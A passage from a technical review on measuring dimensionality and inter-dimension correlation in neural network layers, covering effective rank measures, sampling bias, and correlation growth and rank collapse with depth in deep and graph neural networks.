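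The mismatch can also run the other way, as in MAE, with few directions overall but many around each point. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) explains that, in vectors representing places on Earth, a surface with low global dimension can fold or twist so that each neighbourhood is more complex than the global average suggests. The paper therefore reports local dimension alongside the participation ratio, a soft count of directions based on the eigenvalues.

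Estimates of intrinsic dimension need caution. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next if the layer stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, as nearly all common layers do. Yet the usual nearest-neighbour estimates rise through the early layers of image networks and of the language models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. So the estimates don't follow the true dimension, even allowing for a constant error. They also underestimate it by more as it grows.

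The estimated dimension of a point cloud can rise when its true dimension doesn't. A thin ribbon is two-dimensional, but if neighbouring points are further apart than the ribbon is wide, they lie nearly along a line and the estimate is close to 1. A layer that widens the ribbon raises the estimate. BYOL's 15.9 is likewise best read as a description of the point cloud at the distance of its nearest neighbours.

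### A redundancy index that measures shape

Yavuz and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficiency of Latent Spaces via the Coupling-Matrix*, take a different approach and examine the whole distribution of relations between pairs. They convert each correlation r to z = √(n − 3) arctanh(r), which for unrelated dimensions is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Their redundancy index is the distance between the distribution of z over all pairs and that normal distribution. They use the energy distance,

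$$2\,\mathbb{E}|Z-G| - \mathbb{E}|Z-Z'| - \mathbb{E}|G-G'|,$$

where Z and Z′ are independent draws from the z values and G and G′ are independent draws from the normal distribution. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Defined this way, the index grows with the sample size. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, z is about 1 with 103 inputs and about 10 with 10,003. The index also penalises a layer with no correlation at all. If whitening sets every measured r to exactly zero, all the z values are 0 and the energy distance is 0.47.

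The algorithm that Yavuz and Yanikoglu print instead starts from a coupling matrix, a d by d matrix of learned weights that the network applies to the layer's vector. It subtracts the median from the off-diagonal weights, divides by the median absolute deviation (MAD), a robust measure of their spread, and then computes the energy distance. They describe this weight-based version as an ablation, but their experiments calculate the index from learned coupling matrices.

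Standardising removes the typical size of the weights and their spread, leaving only the shape of the distribution, meaning its skew, the weight of its tails and any separate clusters. Normally distributed weights score about zero whether they are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01 or on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Multiplying every off-diagonal weight by 100 does not change the score. A layer in which a few pairs have unusually strong couplings will score high, but one in which all pairs have equally strong couplings with a little normal noise will score near zero. The index therefore cannot replace a, which measures size.

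Yavuz and Yanikoglu trained many small networks with different settings on variants of the MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and plotted accuracy against the index for each dataset. On most datasets, the accurate one-layer networks had an index below 0.01, and one-layer networks with an index above 0.012 did badly. Autoencoders reconstructed their inputs much worse when their index exceeded about the same value.

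For comparison with that threshold, a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, scores 0.0119 in their comparison of distributions. The trials also drew learning rates from between one millionth and 1, and a learning rate that ruins training could cause both low accuracy and oddly distributed weights, regardless of redundancy.

The threshold failed in their larger networks. In two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-100, the first layer's index often climbed to between 1.0 and 1.2, about a hundred times the threshold, when that layer had at least 4,608 units. The best accuracy, 38.0%, came from a network with 4,608 units in each layer. Yavuz and Yanikoglu conclude that some redundancy can be beneficial, but the result is equally consistent with the index responding to something other than redundancy. A histogram of the absolute correlations is a simpler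 way to tell whether a given value of a comes from a few strong pairs or many weak ones, and it preserves the size of the correlations.

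## How does correlation between dimensions limit effective rank?

Correlation between dimensions limits some measures of effective rank, and in wide layers the limit is low. If a 4,096-dimensional layer has an average absolute correlation of 0.1, its participation ratio can't exceed 98, but another common measure of effective rank can exceed 2,000.

### Ways of counting directions

Each measure of effective rank starts from a list of non-negative numbers that describe how much the layer's representations vary in each direction. These are the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix C or correlation matrix R, or the singular values σ of the representation matrix Z.

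Numerical rank is the number of singular values above a threshold. A threshold is needed because rounding errors make almost every singular value slightly larger than zero. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) gives a standard choice, which is the largest singular value times the longer side of the matrix times about 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers. If the longer side is 25,600 rows, a singular value counts when it is at least 0.26% of the largest. Numerical rank can depend heavily on the threshold, so *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) reports it at three thresholds, along with the number of components needed to reach 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.9% of the total squared singular values.

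Entropy effective rank needs no threshold. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, divide the singular values by their sum, so that they add up to 1 like probabilities, and take the exponential of the entropy:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the entropy is ln k and the effective rank is k. Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and equals the ordinary rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Their example is a 4 by 4 matrix in which each variable has correlation ρ with two of the others and ρ² with the third. Its rank stays at 4 for every ρ strictly between −1 and 1, but its effective rank falls as the correlation strengthens, to 3.08 at ρ = 0.5.

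Effective rank can be computed for any matrix, and the result depends on which one is used. Garrido and colleagues use the projector's output matrix Z and call the result RankMe. De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, also use the singular values of the embedding matrix, whereas *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026) uses the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. When Z is centred, its singular values give a higher effective rank than the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix C, unless all the nonzero values are equal, because the spectrum of Z is flatter. The result also depends on whether the column means are subtracted. The RankMe formula does not subtract them, while *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) does, because the mean direction otherwise dominates the spectrum.

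The participation ratio uses squares instead of logarithms:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio also equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the ordinary rank by one but hardly changes the participation ratio. Confusingly, *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* and Balduzzi (2026), in *Differential Functionalism*, both call the participation ratio "effective rank".

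Stable rank is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) reports it alongside entropy effective rank because stable rank is very sensitive to a single dominant direction and hardly at all to how the remaining variance is distributed.

Suppose that one direction carries half of a layer's variance and 1,000 others share the other half equally. The counts then disagree by a factor of up to 500:

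| Count | Value |
|---|---|
| Numerical rank | 1,001 |
| Entropy effective rank, singular values of centred Z | 928 |
| Directions needed for 90% of the variance | 801 |
| Entropy effective rank, eigenvalues of C | 63 |
| Participation ratio, eigenvalues of C | 4.0 |
| Stable rank | 2.0 |

The participation ratio can never exceed the entropy effective rank of the same eigenvalues. Let p_i be each eigenvalue's share of the total. The participation ratio is 1/Σp_i², and Σp_i² is the average of the p_i, weighted by the p_i themselves. The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

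$$\ln \mathrm{PR} = -\ln \sum_i p_i\, p_i \;\le\; -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

*Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) gives this argument and adds that the entropy count and the participation ratio differ only by a constant factor for smoothly decaying spectra. The factor can still be noticeable. In *Effective Dimensionality* (2020), Del Giudice found an entropy count of 17.47 and a participation ratio of 10.78 for 30 personality scores from 617,180 people.

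### From correlations to the participation ratio

For the correlation matrix R, the participation ratio follows exactly from the correlations. The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues is its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. R has d ones on its diagonal, so its trace is d. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is the trace of R², which for a symmetric matrix is the sum of all the squared entries. The diagonal contributes d, and the d(d − 1) other entries contribute their mean square, q, each. Therefore

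$$\mathrm{PR}(R) = \frac{d^2}{d + d(d-1)q} = \frac{d}{1+(d-1)q}.$$

The average absolute correlation a doesn't determine q, but it confines it. The variance of the absolute correlations is q − a², which can't be negative, so q is at least a². No correlation exceeds 1 in absolute value, so squaring never makes one larger, and q is at most a. Hence

$$\frac{d}{1+(d-1)a} \;\le\; \mathrm{PR}(R) \;\le\; \frac{d}{1+(d-1)a^2}.$$

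The three-dimension example from earlier, with correlations 0.9, 0.1 and −0.2, has a = 0.4 and q ≈ 0.287. Its participation ratio is 3/1.573, or 1.91, between the bounds of 1.67 and 2.27. The eigenvalues of its correlation matrix are about 1.91, 1.04 and 0.05, which give the same participation ratio and an entropy effective rank of 2.07.

The participation ratio reaches the upper bound when every pair has the same absolute correlation, and the lower bound when each pair is either perfectly correlated or uncorrelated. For the same a, strong correlations within a few groups of dimensions therefore lower the ratio more than weak correlations everywhere. Because q − a² is the variance of the absolute correlations, readers can compute the exact ratio if a paper reports both a and the standard deviation of the absolute correlations.

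### What a correlation of 0.1 allows

With d = 4,096 and a = 0.1, the bounds are 4,096/410.5 and 4,096/41.95, or about 10 and 98. A correlation of 0.1 means that one dimension explains only 1% of another's variance, but each dimension can overlap with 4,095 others, and these overlaps add up.

Whether this counts as severe collapse depends on the pattern. Here are three layers of 4,096 dimensions, all with a close to 0.1:

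| How the dimensions arise | q | Participation ratio of R | Entropy effective rank, eigenvalues of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal groups of identical copies | 0.100 | 10 | 10 |
| Random mixtures of 64 independent signals | 0.016 | 63 | 64 |
| One weak signal common to all, plus independent noise in each | 0.010 | 98 | 2,464 |

The layers made of copies and mixtures have collapsed by any definition, since more than 98% of their directions carry no variance. In the layer with a common signal, one direction carries 10% of the variance and the other 4,095 share the remaining 90% equally. Its participation ratio is 98, but calling it 98-dimensional would be misleading, because the ratio squares the eigenvalues and the one large eigenvalue then outweighs the thousands of small ones.

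The entropy count is never below the participation ratio, so the lower bound holds for it too. The upper bound doesn't, but correlation still limits the entropy count, though much less tightly. For a given sum of squared shares, entropy is greatest when one eigenvalue is large and the rest are equal, as in the table's bottom row. The entropy count of a 4,096-dimensional layer with a = 0.1 can therefore be at most 2,464. A value of 0.1 rules out a fully used layer, but the spectrum is needed to distinguish a mild common signal from a collapse to ten directions.

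### The same value at different widths

If a stays fixed while the layer gets wider, the upper bound on the participation ratio approaches 1/a² and the lower bound approaches 1/a. For a = 0.1:

| Width d | Possible participation ratio of R | As a share of the width |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 9 to 39 | 14% to 61% |
| 512 | 10 to 84 | 1.9% to 16% |
| 4,096 | 10 to 98 | 0.24% to 2.4% |

An average absolute correlation of a = 0.1 can describe a 64-dimensional layer in fairly good condition, but at 4,096 dimensions it means a participation ratio below 3% of the width. Values of a therefore can't be used to compare collapse between layers of different widths, but participation ratios reported with the width d can.

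In *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) derived the same ceiling for neurons. If every pair of neurons has correlation ρ, the dimensionality stays below 1/ρ², however many neurons are recorded. If the neurons form Q separate clusters, with correlation ρ inside each cluster and none between clusters, the ceiling rises to Q/ρ². For example, ten large clusters with ρ = 0.5 have a ceiling of 40. Their average absolute correlation is only about 0.05, and the ceiling would be 400 if every pair had that correlation.

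Wide layers therefore need very small correlations to keep their effective rank high relative to their width. For the participation ratio of R to reach half the width, q must be no more than 1/(d − 1), so a can be at most about 0.016 in a layer of 4,096 dimensions. The noise floor for 1,000 samples is higher, at 0.025, so with that few samples even independent dimensions would appear too correlated.

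### Correlation matrix or covariance matrix

The bounds hold only for R, in which every dimension has variance 1. On the covariance matrix, each squared correlation is weighted by the variances $s_i^2$ and $s_j^2$ of its two dimensions:

$$\mathrm{PR}(C) = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}^2\, s_i^2 s_j^2}.$$

*Vanishing Nodes* (Chang and Lin, 2019) measures redundancy by the reciprocal of PR(C), which ranges from 1/d when the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance to 1 when they are all perfectly correlated. If the variances are equal, PR(C) equals PR(R), and the reciprocal is the average squared correlation, including each dimension's correlation of 1 with itself.

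When variances are unequal, PR(R) can be much larger or much smaller than PR(C). In the earlier example of a layer with ten independent dimensions of variance 1 and 502 dimensions of variance one millionth, PR(C) is about 10. If the low-variance dimensions are all independent, PR(R) is 512. If they are copies of one another, PR(R) is 1.04, because standardising gives every dimension equal weight and the copies make up 98% of the dimensions. Rotating the layer's vectors can change PR(R) but not PR(C).

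Del Giudice recommends the correlation matrix when the variables have arbitrary or incommensurable units, and otherwise bases the choice on whether variables with large variances should count for more. A hidden layer's dimensions usually feed the same weighted sums in the next layer, so their relative scales are meaningful and the covariance matrix is the natural choice for counting directions. The correlation matrix is suited to converting the average absolute correlation a into a number of dimensions.

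### Too few samples make a layer look collapsed

Chance correlations lower the measured participation ratio even when the true correlations are zero. For independent, normally distributed columns, the expected squared correlation in a sample of n rows is 1/(n − 1). Putting this in place of q gives

$$\mathrm{PR}(R) \approx \frac{d}{1+\frac{d-1}{n-1}},$$

which is d/2 when n = d. A perfectly healthy 4,096-dimensional layer measured on 4,096 inputs would therefore seem to have a participation ratio of about 2,048. The entropy effective rank of the same eigenvalues falls less, to about 0.61d.

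Chun and colleagues found a general rule for the covariance matrix. If γ is the true participation ratio, P the number of inputs and Q the number of recorded units, then on average

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

Here γ describes an imagined unlimited population of units, of which the experimenter has recorded only a sample. This suits brain recordings, but for a network layer the researcher normally has every unit and wants the dimensionality of that layer. The 1/Q term is then part of the answer, and only the 1/P term (1/n in this notation) is error. A measured value of 90 from 483 inputs would then correspond to a true value of about 111. The correction assumes large numbers and rows of similar length, so a few extreme inputs can make it inaccurate. It also becomes very unstable when the measured value is close to n.

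The denominator of the participation ratio is, up to a constant, the average squared inner product between pairs of centred rows. The usual calculation also pairs each row with itself. These terms are large whatever the geometry, and they cause the error because they make up a large share of the average in a small sample. The better remedy from Chun and colleagues leaves out every term that uses the same input twice, with a matching correction for the means. Its running time grows with the size of the data at the same rate as that of the usual calculation.

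One test used a Llama 3 language model with 4,096 dimensions per layer, taking the last token of each of 483 sentences in nine languages. Even if all 4,096 dimensions were independent, 483 sentences would give a measured ratio of only about 430. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was far too low in every layer, though it kept the broad pattern across layers. The corrected estimate also showed finer differences between layers.

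Sampling error matters most in comparisons. If one model's statistics come from 2,000 inputs and another's from 50,000, the model with fewer inputs will tend to look more collapsed. Del Giudice suggests shrinkage estimators, which pull the sample eigenvalues closer together to undo the extra spread from small samples. Using the same inputs for both models is simpler and removes most of the problem. For language models, n should be the effective sample size, not the number of tokens.

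### Which count to report

Reporting PR(R) alongside q adds no information, because each determines the other once d is known. PR(C) is more useful to report with a, because it includes the differences in variance that a leaves out. The entropy effective rank of the same eigenvalues takes little extra computation and shows whether a low participation ratio comes from a few dominant directions or from the remaining directions having almost no variance.

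The entropy effective rank of Z's singular values is the usual choice for comparison with work on self-supervised learning. Garrido and colleagues found that 25,600 samples are enough to estimate it accurately for outputs of up to 2,048 dimensions. This is consistent with a calculation for a flat spectrum of 2,048 dimensions, where sampling error would lower the participation ratio by about 7% but the entropy effective rank by only about 1%. Garrido and colleagues recommend using it to compare only runs of the same training method, because rank isn't the only thing that affects accuracy.

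Numerical rank is useful for finding directions that are exactly empty, such as those after a bottleneck layer, provided the threshold is reported with it. For every count, readers need to know the layer, the matrix, whether the columns were centred, and both n and d. An effective rank of 60, reported alone, could describe a layer with one dominant direction and 1,000 minor ones, or a layer that uses 60 directions equally.

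## Why do dimensions become more correlated as networks get deeper?

Dimensions become more correlated with depth even in untrained networks. Each layer recombines the dimensions of the previous layer, and when the weights are random, these combinations overlap a little more at each step. In graph networks, correlation also rises because each layer mixes the vectors of neighbouring nodes.

### Random linear layers

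A weight matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, by amounts equal to its singular values. If every layer scaled one direction by 1.2 and another by 0.8, their standard deviations would differ by a factor of 58 after ten layers. Random layers don't favour the same direction each time, but the gap still grows. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues, 2020) draws on a result from random matrix theory that the gap between the two largest singular values of a product grows exponentially with the number of matrices. After rescaling, the product tends to a matrix of rank one. In that limit, all inputs land on a single line, and every correlation between dimensions is 1 or −1.

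The width of the layers sets the speed. Suppose a layer has d inputs with covariance matrix C and d outputs, and its weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The covariance of two outputs has an average square of tr(C²)/d², and each output has a variance of about tr(C)/d. Dividing gives the mean squared correlation q of the outputs, which turns out to be the reciprocal of the inputs' participation ratio. The formula that links q to the participation ratio then gives the second step:

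$$q_{\text{out}} \approx \frac{\operatorname{tr}(C^2)}{(\operatorname{tr} C)^2} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{in}}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{out}}} \approx \frac{1}{d} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{in}}}.$$

Each random layer adds 1/d to the reciprocal of the participation ratio. If the network's inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the participation ratio after L layers is about d/(L + 1). The correlations are roughly normal with mean square L/d, so the average absolute correlation a is about 0.8√(L/d).

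| Random linear layers | a, width 512 | Participation ratio, width 512 | a, width 4,096 | Participation ratio, width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 256 | 0.01 | 2,048 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 47 | 0.04 | 372 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.09 | 80 |

The approximation holds while the depth is much smaller than the width. Real inputs usually start with a low participation ratio, and the layers reduce it further.

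Chang and Lin derived the same dependence in more general form and named the effect "vanishing nodes". Their indicator, the reciprocal of the participation ratio of the covariance matrix, is approximately

$$R \approx \frac{1}{d} + \frac{L}{d}\left(\frac{\mu_2}{\mu_1^2} - 1 - s_1\right),$$

where μ₁ and μ₂ depend on the activation function and s₁ on how the weights are drawn. For normally distributed weights and no activation function the bracket is 1, which gives the rule above. For orthogonal weights, which rotate vectors without stretching any direction, and the tanh activation function, they put the bracket at 0, so depth does no harm at the start of training. The derivation treats the network as linear around its average output. Simulations with a similar activation function agreed closely with the formula at widths of 200 and 500 and depths from 10 to 100, both for random inputs and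 for the MNIST images of handwritten digits.

### What ReLU adds

ReLU directly lowers the correlation between two normally distributed dimensions, for example from 0.5 to 0.43. But its outputs are never negative, so every dimension has a positive mean and the activation vectors of all inputs share a common component. If the values before ReLU are normally distributed, this component makes up 1/π, or about 32%, of the vectors' average squared length.

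Each later layer starts from vectors that already point partly the same way, and they become more alike with depth. In a very wide random network without biases (the constants that layers usually add), two perpendicular inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten.

The common component affects Pearson correlation only if it varies across inputs, which it does when inputs differ in overall size. Without biases, doubling an input doubles every activation, so the dimensions grow and shrink together. If the lengths of the inputs have a standard deviation of half their mean, two dimensions with typical shared components have an absolute correlation of about 0.09 after one ReLU layer and about 0.58 after ten, measured just before the next activation. Widening the layers reduces the correlation caused by random linear maps but not this effect,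 which can be removed by rescaling all inputs to the same length.

In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) describes a related problem in networks whose blocks add their output to a running total. If a block consists of one weight matrix followed by ReLU, every block adds a non-negative vector. These vectors all have a component along the same direction, and these components add up to what Everett calls a "mean spike". The alignment between blocks is 0.32, the same value as above. A second weight matrix after the activation scrambles the direction and brings the alignment to zero, which is one reason current transformers use two matrices per block.

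In *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024) passed 1,000 random inputs through an untrained ReLU network 512 dimensions wide. After every fifth layer they counted the directions needed to hold 99% of the variance, and the count fell with depth. Since they used the same inputs throughout, the small sample can't explain the trend. They also found that in an untrained copy of CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into one 512-dimensional space, the image vectors needed only 25 directions and the caption vectors 230. Both encoders are transformers, so the gap suggests that the data or the details of the encoder can matter as much as depth.

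### Whether training repairs the collapse

Training can change the weights, so collapse at the start may not last. Chang and Lin trained tanh networks with 100 layers of 500 dimensions on MNIST. In some runs at a learning rate of 0.01, the indicator rose to 1, which means a single direction carried all the variance. In the other runs it rose and then fell, but stayed above its initial value.

They then did 31,680 training runs at depths from 25 to 500, with weights scaled to keep gradients from vanishing or exploding. They counted a run as successful if it reached 90% training accuracy within 100 epochs (passes through the data). The 13,101 failed runs had an average indicator of 0.995. The successful runs averaged 0.32, which corresponds to a participation ratio of about 3 in a 500-dimensional layer, so even the networks that worked had collapsed severely by ordinary standards. Chang and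 Lin remark that a classifier with ten outputs doesn't need 500 independent dimensions.

Two interventions support the view that extreme collapse causes the failures. The first gave each weight matrix a rank of 30, which brought the indicator to about 1 in a 50-layer network without changing the size of the gradients. The network could still learn the logical AND of two bits, but not their XOR, a four-class version of AND, or MNIST. With ordinary weights, it learned XOR in about five epochs. The second intervention kept the weights orthogonal throughout training, and all 20 runs succeeded even at a depth of 500 and a learning rate of 0.01. However, orthogonal weights also keep gradients well behaved, so the second intervention isolates the effect of correlation less well than the first.

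Daneshmand and colleagues found the same link in ReLU networks 128 dimensions wide, trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing images. The numerical rank of the last hidden layer fell with depth, and networks with more than ten layers learned almost nothing in 75 epochs. A short pre-training step that raised the rank made plain networks trainable again, even at large depths.

These networks lacked the skip connections and normalisation layers that nearly all current deep networks have, so their collapse rates don't apply to modern models.

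### Correlation by depth in graph networks

Each layer of a graph neural network performs two steps. Propagation replaces each node's vector with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' vectors, and transformation multiplies the result by a weight matrix. A graph convolutional network (GCN) sets the averaging weights from the number of neighbours, while a graph attention network (GAT) learns them.

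Jin and colleagues trained networks of 2 to 50 layers, ten times each, to classify papers in citation networks, and computed the average absolute correlation between the final layer's dimensions. The correlation reached about 0.6 at ten layers and kept rising, exceeding 0.95 at 50 layers for both GCN and GAT on the Cora and Citeseer datasets.

They tested propagation and transformation separately. To test propagation, they gave each node of the Cora graph 100 random, uncorrelated features and repeatedly averaged them over neighbours, without any weights. The correlation rose steadily, both on the whole graph and on its largest connected part. To test transformation, they passed random features through an untrained network with no graph, and the correlation rose with and without an activation function. The second test exaggerates the effect because its hidden layers had only 16 dimensions.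 By the rule for random layers, the reciprocal of the participation ratio grows 32 times as fast with 16 dimensions as with 512.

Jin and colleagues also cite *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks* (Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada, 2019) for the claim that deeper networks extract more redundant features. That study instead measured the cosine similarity between the weight vectors of trained units. On MNIST, similar weight vectors became more common with depth under sigmoid, ELU and SELU activations, but not under tanh or ReLU. The study is therefore weak support for a general law, particularly since its fully connected networks had at most a few hidden layers.

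### DeCorr

To test whether correlation was hurting accuracy, Jin and colleagues added two losses to the usual training objective and called the method DeCorr. The first compares the covariance matrix C of each hidden layer with the identity matrix I, after scaling both to the same size:

$$\ell_D = \left\lVert \frac{C}{\lVert C\rVert_F} - \frac{I}{\sqrt d} \right\rVert_F, \qquad \ell_D^2 = 2 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}(C)}{d}}.$$

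Here ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Expanding the square gives the second equation, which shows that the loss is a function of the participation ratio. The loss is zero when the layer uses all its dimensions equally and grows as the layer collapses. To save time, the method estimates C from a random sample of nodes whose size is the square root of the total.

The second loss trains a small classifier to tell whether a hidden vector and an input vector belong to the same node, which rewards the network for keeping information about the input. Jin and colleagues apply this loss at every fifth layer.

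The table shows test accuracy in per cent for GCNs, averaged over five runs. DGN, a normalisation method that keeps groups of similar nodes apart, was the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

| Dataset | Plain, 2 layers | Plain, 30 layers | DGN, 30 layers | DeCorr, 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.2 | 13.1 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
| Citeseer | 70.6 | 9.4 | 52.6 | 67.3 |
| Pubmed | 79.3 | 18.0 | 76.9 | 77.3 |
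| CoauthorCS | 92.3 | 3.3 | 84.4 | 84.5 |

DeCorr rescues networks that otherwise fail completely, but its lead over DGN is large only on Citeseer, and its 30-layer networks are still worse than plain two-layer ones on every dataset. Depth helped only when Jin and colleagues deleted the features of the validation and test nodes, so that the network had to use information from more distant nodes. In that setting, DeCorr, sometimes combined with batch normalisation, had the best result in 8 of 12 comparisons, though three of those leads were 0.1 points.

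Another experiment on Cora reports both correlation and accuracy. Row distance is the average distance between the nodes' vectors after scaling them to the same length, so a value near zero means that the nodes have become indistinguishable. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output.

| GCN on Cora | Accuracy, 15 layers | a, 15 layers | Row distance, 15 layers | Accuracy, 30 layers | a, 30 layers | Row distance, 30 layers |
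|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21.9% | 0.84 | 0.02 | 13.2% | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Residual connections | 76.8% | 0.34 | 0.56 | 75.6% | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| DeCorr | 76.9% | 0.15 | 0.58 | 72.6% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Both | 79.4% | 0.25 | 0.59 | 77.3% | 0.22 | 0.60 |

By 15 layers, the plain network's rows and columns have both collapsed. DeCorr repairs both, so we can't credit the gain in accuracy to lower correlation alone. At 30 layers, the network with residual connections is more accurate than the one with DeCorr, even though its correlation is twice as high. Once average absolute correlation is well below the level of the failed networks, it no longer predicts which network is better.

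The best evidence that correlation matters separately from row distance comes from 15-layer GATs on Citeseer. DGN kept the row distance high, at about 0.6, but its correlation was also about 0.6, compared with 0.35 for DeCorr. DeCorr reached 63.2% accuracy and DGN 52.6%. However, the two methods differ in more than correlation, and those other differences could contribute to the accuracy gap.

DeCorr also improved GCNII, a graph network designed for depth, but unevenly. On Cora and Citeseer the changes were below one point. On Cornell the gains were four to five points, but only about 37 of that graph's 183 nodes are in the test set, so each test node accounts for 2.7 points.

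### Rank collapse as a common cause

In *Rank Collapse Causes Over-Smoothing and Over-Correlation in Graph Neural Networks*, Roth and Liebig (2023) argue that similar rows and similar columns result from the same process. They analyse networks without activation functions, in which layer k turns the representation matrix X into AXW⁽ᵏ⁾, where A is the propagation matrix and W⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the layer's weights.

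The argument is simplest when A is symmetric. Its eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on are patterns across the nodes, and propagation only multiplies each pattern by its eigenvalue λ. Write the input as a sum of these patterns, with a vector cᵢ that lists how much of pattern i each dimension contains. After l layers,

$$X^{(l)} = \sum_i \lambda_i^{\,l}\; v_i\, c_i^{T}\, W^{(1)} W^{(2)} \cdots W^{(l)}.$$

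Every pattern goes through the same product of weight matrices, and only the factor λᵢˡ differs between patterns. If one eigenvalue is larger in absolute value than all the others, its pattern outgrows the rest exponentially. Every column then becomes a multiple of v₁, so X has rank one and all correlations are 1 or −1. The weights could prevent this only by cancelling v₁ almost exactly, and the probability of that tends to zero as depth increases.

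Whether the nodes also look alike depends on v₁, the dominant eigenvector of the propagation matrix A. In a GCN, v₁ varies only with the number of neighbours, so the nodes' vectors differ in length but not in direction, which is over-smoothing. If A has negative weights, v₁ can change sharply between neighbours, and the columns are fully correlated without any smoothing. When propagation is a plain average, v₁ is the same at every node, so every column tends to a constant and the measured average absolute correlation a reflects only the small differences that remain.

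The theorem also shows how the average absolute correlation, a, can stay low despite the collapse. If j eigenvalues tie for the largest absolute value, the rank falls to at most j instead of one. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs*, which extends the theory, notes that the columns may then not be strongly correlated, just as random mixtures of many signals have a low a.

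Dirichlet energy, the usual measure of over-smoothing, adds up squared differences between neighbouring nodes, so it also falls when activations shrink. Roth and Liebig found that it went to zero in their random networks only for this reason, and doubling the weights stopped the decline. The survey *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) reports later work in which numerical rank fell to one across many kinds of graph network, while Dirichlet energy did not reflect the loss of quality at around ten layers. The survey also covers Nicolas Keriven's result that a few propagation steps can improve learning, because they shrink differences within a community of nodes before they erase differences between communities. The early rise in correlation is therefore not necessarily harmful.

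Roth and Liebig's remedy is to give each layer two or more propagation matrices with separate weights, as in A₁XW₁ + A₂XW₂, so that different dimensions can follow different patterns. A residual connection is a special case in which A₂ is the identity matrix. Multi-head attention has the same form, but softmax makes each head's weights sum to one, so all heads have the same dominant pattern, the constant one, and the benefit is lost.

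They tested this by measuring how well eight-layer ReLU networks with 32 dimensions per layer could fit the labels of nine datasets. The two-matrix network fitted nearly all of them almost perfectly within 250 steps. A network with one learned propagation matrix needed far longer and was unstable, and widening it didn't help. This agrees with the theory but tests it only indirectly, because they recorded training loss, not rank or correlation. A good fit to the training labels also doesn't show that a network will do well on new nodes.

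### The dispute over graph attention networks

In *Adaptive Depth Graph Attention Networks*, Zhou, Du and colleagues (2023) repeated the correlation measurement on GATs and came to the opposite conclusion from Jin and colleagues. They trained GATs of 2 to 30 layers on Pubmed with ten random seeds. The average absolute correlation did not rise steadily with depth, and its changes did not match those in accuracy. The row distance stayed at about 0.59 at every depth.

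The two studies probably disagree because only one study's deep networks failed to train. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of GATs on Cora fell from 80.9% at 2 layers to 13.0% at 30, no better than guessing among seven classes. Zhou and colleagues' GATs stayed at around 70 to 75% on Cora as layers were added, and they suspect that the initial weights account for the difference. If so, strong correlation occurs in deep GATs that fail to train and is not an inevitable result of depth alone.

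Roth and Liebig's theorem covers GATs with a single attention head, but it concerns the limit of infinite depth, so it doesn't establish whether a network of a given finite depth will collapse. The speed of collapse depends on the ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue to the largest. If the ratio is 0.99, the second pattern still has 74% of its initial strength relative to the first after 30 layers, and a 30-layer network could easily show no collapse.

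Zhou and colleagues instead blame over-squashing, the compression of information from an exponentially growing neighbourhood into a fixed-length vector. Their evidence is that accuracy improved a great deal when they doubled the width at every layer. But extra width also slows the growth of correlation under random transformations, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations. They also found that only residual connections, among earlier remedies, clearly helped GATs, which matches the Cora results above.

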